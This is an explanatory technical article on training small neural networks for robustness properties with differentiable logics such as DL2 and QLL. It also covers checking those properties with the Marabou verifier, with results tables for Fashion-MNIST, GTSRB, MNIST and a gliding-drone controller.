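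Both kinds of augmentation left the small networks less robust than the baseline, which surprised the authors. They note that random sampling rarely finds harmful perturbations in so many dimensions. That explains why random copies didn't help, but not why they did harm, or why copies made with FGSM failed too. The FGSM copies may have failed because a fixed set goes out of date as the weights change, while adversarial training attacks the current network at every step. When the researchers repeated the test with an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation improved robustness over the baseline, but less than adversarial training and constraint loss did. The harm from augmentation therefore seems to depend on the size or type of network.

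Only the network trained with the LR penalty on Fashion-MNIST showed some resistance to LR attacks. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how demanding L = 10 is. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, an attacker can push all the pixels in the harmful direction at once, so the absolute values of a score's slopes must add up to at most 10. Across the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image, that allows an average slope of about 0.013, so turning one pixel from black to white could move a score by only 0.013 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. The GTSRB traffic signs have 2,304 pixels, so the same L allows an average slope of only 0.004. The limit is about three times as strict per pixel on GTSRB, where even LR training failed.

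These rankings could also change with a different penalty weight β. The study used β = 0.2 for every constraint, although the penalties differ in size, and adversarial training has no such weight.

### Training for other regions and properties

Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework extended constraint loss in three ways. First, the input region can be any box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, rather than only a ball around an image. This suits controllers whose inputs are physical quantities such as speed or pitch angle. Second, the GradNorm algorithm balances the ordinary loss and the constraint loss during training, so the engineer does not have to guess β. Third, a modified version of AutoPGD replaces plain PGD, whose strength depends heavily on its settings.

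The LAIV study tested its framework by training a small convolutional network on MNIST for SR, with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. One version used DL2, and another used a fuzzy logic, which grades truth on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure (%) | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| Constraint security | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

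DL2 raised constraint security from almost nothing to 92.38% and lowered accuracy by 2.34 points. The fuzzy logic gave about the same security but lowered accuracy by 13 points, so the translation of the formula matters as well as the formula itself. The figures are slightly too favorable, because the researchers used test set results to pick the best of the last ten epochs.

In the same paper, training for LR made the drone controller, a network without classes, less accurate. The controller's output can range from 0.181 to 0.193. With ordinary training, its typical error was about 3% of that range, and attacks broke LR in every case. Training for LR with DL2 raised constraint security to 71.88% and the error to about 15% of the range. Training with the fuzzy logic raised constraint security to 93.75% and the error to about 18%.

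The drone should follow a sloping line, so whether it is "above the line" depends on two coordinates together. A box sets fixed limits for each coordinate, so it can only approximate the region above the line.

### What a low constraint loss guarantees

Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the constraint is satisfied. During training, however, the system calculates the loss only at the points that PGD finds, so a loss of zero there doesn't prove that the constraint holds in the rest of the ball. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) states more generally that training with logical losses gives no formal guarantee that a property holds in all cases.

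In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) raise the further objection that the loss is never exactly zero in practice. A small positive average is ambiguous. An average SR penalty of 0.1 could mean that every image exceeds the limit by 0.1, or that one image in a hundred exceeds it by 10 and the others satisfy the property. Capucci and colleagues propose a logic in which the loss value corresponds to a degree of truth. Their theorem covers only formulas without "for every", so it does not extend to the whole ball either.

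Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, defined DL2 and several other logics in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. They found and corrected errors in earlier publications. Such checks can show that a translation has the mathematical properties its designers intended, but not that training with it will produce a robust network.

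A low loss may also reflect a weak attack. Suppose a perturbation changes a score by 6 when SR allows 10. The DL2 penalty is 0 there and stays 0 if the perturbation changes slightly in any direction, so an attack that tries to increase the penalty has no slope to follow. Flinkow and colleagues identify these flat regions as a likely reason for DL2's poor results in their 2026 experiments. They trained networks for SCR on MNIST with DL2, and an attack based on the DL2 penalty found no violations. An attack based on a different penalty reduced the same networks' constraint security to 62.7%, and Marabou could prove the property for only 24.2% of the images it checked.

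The original DL2 procedure avoids this problem because it searches for a violation by minimising the penalty for the opposite statement, "the change is more than 10". At a change of 6 that penalty is 4, and it shrinks as the change grows, so the attack has a direction to follow. The flat regions are therefore a problem for attacks that try to increase the property's own DL2 penalty, and an engineer can choose a different attack without changing the property.

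Certified training addresses the gap between attack and proof more directly. For each image, it calculates limits on the network's outputs across the ball, much as Marabou calculates intervals for neurons, and trains on the worst output those limits allow. PGD can underestimate the worst loss in the ball, but the certified loss is never below it, so a low enough certified loss proves the property around that image. However, loose limits penalise the network for violations that cannot occur, which can reduce its accuracy. The 2022 study did not compare certified training with its other methods, and the 2025 framework leaves it to future work.

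## Verifying the trained networks with Marabou

An attack can miss a violation, so Casadio and colleagues also checked networks with Marabou. To make this feasible, they cut the hidden layer from 100 ReLU neurons to 30. This reduces the number of possible combinations of ReLU states from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁹, and the number of weights in a Fashion-MNIST network from 79,400 to 23,800.

### Procedure and results

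For each dataset, the researchers trained a baseline network and three others, one each with the SCR, SR and LR penalties. They then used Marabou to check whether CR, SR with δ = 10 and LR with L = 10 held around each of 200 test images, always with ε = 0.1. They did not check SCR or include adversarially trained networks, which had resisted SR and SCR attacks best.

Each Marabou query combines constraints for the ball and the network with inequalities that describe a violation. CR is violated if any of the nine wrong classes scores as high as the correct one. Vehicle's tutorial uses nine queries per image, and the property holds if Marabou returns UNSAT for all nine. For SR, each of the ten scores could rise or fall too far, which makes 20 cases.

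The table gives constraint satisfaction in per cent.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: CR | SR | LR | GTSRB: CR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCR | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SR | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| LR | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

With 200 images, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.5, but 65.8 is not. A count of 131 out of 199 would round to 65.8, so one image may have been excluded, perhaps because Marabou ran out of time. Casadio and colleagues don't report a time limit or the number of undecided queries. Some of the images counted as failing a property may therefore be undecided rather than proven violations.

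### Training for a stronger property

LR training raised the number of images on which Marabou verified SR from one to all 200 on Fashion-MNIST, and from none to 194 on GTSRB. The authors conclude that training for a stronger property helps an engineer verify a weaker one. The effect is large, but as with the attack results, it could instead be due to the LR limit being ten times as strict as the SR limit during training. Marabou checked SR at the looser limit for both networks.

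That difference matters because PGD can miss the worst point in the ball. If it finds a change of 9.9, the SR penalty is zero and training stops correcting the network there, but a change of 10.5 elsewhere in the ball would make Marabou reject the image. A network trained to keep changes near 1 has a much larger margin for such misses. An SR penalty with δ = 1 would provide the same margin, so the more cautious conclusion is that networks should be trained with a stricter limit than the one to be verified.

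The paper's other example is that SCR training improves verified CR, from three images to four on Fashion-MNIST and from one to two on GTSRB. One extra image in 200, from a single training run, is too little to support the claim. Even a larger improvement would not test the lesson, because SCR is not stronger than CR on the raw scores that these networks produce.

### Why so few SR networks satisfy CR

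The LR-trained network satisfies SR around every Fashion-MNIST image but CR around only 34%. On GTSRB the figures are 97% and 4.5%. SR with δ = 10 guarantees the correct class only if that class leads by more than 20, so wherever SR holds and CR fails, the lead is 20 or less. That applies to 66% of the Fashion-MNIST images and at least 92.5% of the GTSRB images. Misclassified images, which have a negative lead, are probably only a small share of these, because the 100-neuron versions classified 86.6% and 93.1% of test images correctly.

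Leads below 20 are unsurprising. If the correct class leads each of the nine others by 5, softmax already gives it a probability of 94%, so widening the lead to 20 brings little further benefit in ordinary training. δ = 10 is a loose limit for networks like these.

A network can also reduce its LR penalty by shrinking all its scores, which would raise verified SR and leave CR unchanged. The GTSRB results come close to that pattern, with SR rising from 0% to 97% while CR rises only from one image to nine. The paper does not report the size of the scores, which would show whether they shrank. But on Fashion-MNIST, verified CR rose from 3 images to 68, which shrinking the scores cannot produce. This is the table's best evidence that LR training made the network's decisions more robust. Casadio and colleagues note that the gain does not follow from their theoretical analysis. It would follow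 if LR training reduced the changes in the scores by more than it reduced the top score's lead over the others.

### The zeros for LR

Marabou verified LR for no image on any network. With these limits, every violation of SR also violates LR, and the baseline and SCR networks violated SR on nearly all images. SR training did not reward reducing output changes much below 10. The result is surprising only for the LR-trained networks, especially on Fashion-MNIST, where the 100-neuron version had shown some resistance to LR attacks.

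One possible cause is the way the researchers wrote the query. The largest pixel change is not a linear expression, but an extra variable t can stand in for it. The query requires t ≤ ε and −t ≤ xⱼ − x̂ⱼ ≤ t for every pixel j. A violation in which score i rises too far is then

f(x)ᵢ − f(x̂)ᵢ > L · t

and a matching inequality covers a fall. If the verifier accepts only ≥ in place of >, the unperturbed image itself meets this condition, because at x = x̂ and t = 0 both sides are 0. Marabou could then report a counterexample for every image on every network, including one whose scores never change. The result would be 0.0% throughout, as in the table.

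Marabou seems to lack strict inequalities. Alberti, in *Rework Marabou support in terms of satisfiability*, a code change for the verification tool CAISAR, notes in a comment that Marabou does not support > or <. The code works around this by shifting the threshold by 0.00001. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, likewise writes a violation of CR with ≥, so a tie counts as a violation. Counting ties this way is harmless for CR and SR, where exact ties are rare, but it would make the LR check unusable.

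Casadio and colleagues do not describe their LR query, so this explanation remains a possibility. The networks may also have actually violated LR, since L = 10 is a demanding limit for 784 pixels, or Marabou may have timed out. Their conclusion that properties such as LR are "not yet feasible" for solvers such as Marabou could refer to either violations or timeouts. The researchers could test the encoding by running the same query on a network with constant scores. That network satisfies LR, so any counterexample would be an artefact of the encoding. Adding a small margin to the right-hand side, as CAISAR does, would remove the problem.

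### A drone controller trained for LR

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, the researchers trained a controller with six inputs and 11 ReLU neurons for LR. The training loss included the largest ratio of output change to input change that PGD could find. They could not put the input distance into their Marabou query, so for verification they replaced LR with a fixed limit on the output change, which is a form of SR. They also stored two copies of the network in one file because Marabou allows only one use of a network per query.

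The table shows the percentage of training points for which Marabou proved this property. L* is the researchers' strictness parameter, and a dash means Marabou timed out before verifying 100 points.

| ε | L* | Ordinary training | LR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | – | 13.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | – | 92.5 |

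With L* = 0.01, both networks scored 100% at every ε. The researchers call the improvement from LR training marginal.

Little can be learned about LR from these figures, because the published limit on the output change is L*/ε, whereas LR implies L·ε. For ε = 0.001 and L* = 0.0001, the published limit is 0.1 and the LR limit is 0.0000001. The figures also fit the published formula badly. The formula gives a limit of 0.1 in both the first and third rows, but the ordinary network passes more often in the larger ball, which is impossible if both rows cover the same points. Timeouts may have left different sets of points, or the program may have used another limit.

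The obstacle was probably in the software rather than in LR itself. With the variable t, linear constraints can express the L∞ distance, and Wu and colleagues state that Marabou's Python interface accepts arbitrary linear constraints.

### Verifying CR with Vehicle and QLL

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for CR in 2026 and verified the same formula with Marabou, which they ran through Vehicle. Engineers often have to write a property three times: as a training loss, as verifier queries, and in a theorem prover that checks the surrounding program. They then have only their own judgement to assure them that the versions agree. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) present a language in which one specification serves all three purposes. The specification can use real-world units and include the conversion to network inputs. In their example, a car's position between −4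 and 4 metres becomes a number between 0 and 1. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the software splits a property into queries that the verifier can handle and combines the answers. It cannot verify formulas that multiply two unknowns, or that nest "there exists" inside "for every". Cordeiro and colleagues call Vehicle the only existing attempt to provide programming-language support for linking real-world quantities to network inputs.

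The 2026 experiments compared several ways of turning a formula into a loss, including DL2 and the researchers' own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). Their CR formula requires the correct class to score at least as high as every other class. The table gives results in per cent for MNIST with ε = 0.2. The number after ± is the standard deviation across five training runs with different random seeds. "Undecided" means Marabou returned no answer within 30 seconds.

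| Training | Accuracy | Constraint security | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| QLL | 96.1 ± 0.8 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

On Fashion-MNIST, also with ε = 0.2, Marabou verified 23.2 ± 9.6% of images for networks trained with QLL and none for those trained with DL2. On MNIST, DL2's constraint security looks as good as QLL's only because the attack used DL2's penalty. An attack based on QLL cut DL2's constraint security to 23.1%.

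QLL's penalty for CR at a perturbed image x is

(1/p) · log Σᵢ exp(p · (f(x)ᵢ − f(x)_c))

where the sum runs over all ten classes and p is 5 in these results. A short calculation, added here, shows how close this is to a familiar method. With p = 1, the expression equals cross-entropy. With p = 5, it is the cross-entropy of the scores multiplied by five, divided by five. PGD chooses x, so training for CR with QLL amounts to adversarial training combined with the ordinary loss. The 2022 study may therefore have left its strongest candidates for verified CR untested when it omitted adversarially trained networks.

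Unlike DL2's penalty, the QLL penalty still has a nonzero gradient once the correct class has the highest score. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between that class and the others, which leaves a margin for points that PGD missed. The strict LR limit may have had a similar effect in 2022.

The results for SCR support this explanation, because the SCR formula has only one comparison, so the logics cannot differ in how they combine comparisons. Marabou verified SCR for 93.4% of MNIST images on the network trained with QLL, and for the same share with another logic whose penalty has no cut-off at zero. With DL2, it verified SCR for 24.2%.

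Relaxing CR made it much easier to verify. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.1, Flinkow and colleagues required only that no perturbation push a clothing image's correct score below a footwear score, or a footwear image's correct score below a clothing score. Marabou verified this for up to 97.4% of images with QLL, 31.0% with DL2 and 19.0% for the baseline.

The 23.2% for CR on Fashion-MNIST is lower than the 34% of 2022, but the ball was twice as wide and the network was different, with two small convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. If the first layer has a stride of 2, it contains at least 676 ReLU neurons, compared with 30 in the whole 2022 network. Flinkow and colleagues also checked their networks at ε = 0.1, the radius used in 2022. On MNIST, verified CR rose to 88.2 ± 2.7% for QLL. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 6.2 ± 13.3% for DL2, well below the 34% of the earlier LR network.

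The large standard deviations suggest that differences of a few points in the 2022 table, where each figure comes from a single trained network, could disappear in a second run. The jump in verified SR is too large to dismiss as variation between runs. Repeating runs requires a lot of computation. Verification in the 2026 study took almost nine days of computing time, more than twice as long as training.

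### Building the limit into the network

An engineer can also obtain LR without a verifier by limiting each layer's weights during training, because the product of the layers' limits, K, is a valid L for the whole network. Under the L∞ distance, a layer's limit is its largest row sum, where a row sum is the total of the absolute weights going into one neuron. If training keeps every row sum at or below 1, K is at most 1.

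Checking CR then takes one run of the network per image. The class cannot change within the ball if its lead exceeds 2Kε, which is 0.2 for K = 1 and ε = 0.1. An image with a smaller lead may still be robust, because K can overestimate the true slope. For example, if one layer copies an input into two ReLU neurons and the next subtracts one copy from the other, the output is always 0, but the row sums are 1 and 2, so K is 2. Strict limits on the weights can also make it harder for the network to fit its data.

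The same calculation shows that the zeros for LR in 2022 depend on the scale of the networks' scores. One could compute K for any of those networks and, if it exceeds 10, divide all the scores by K/10. The network would then satisfy LR with L = 10 around every image, with no change to any classification or CR result. A fixed L is therefore easy to meet if the scores can be rescaled freely, but it is hard to train a network whose leads are large compared with its L.
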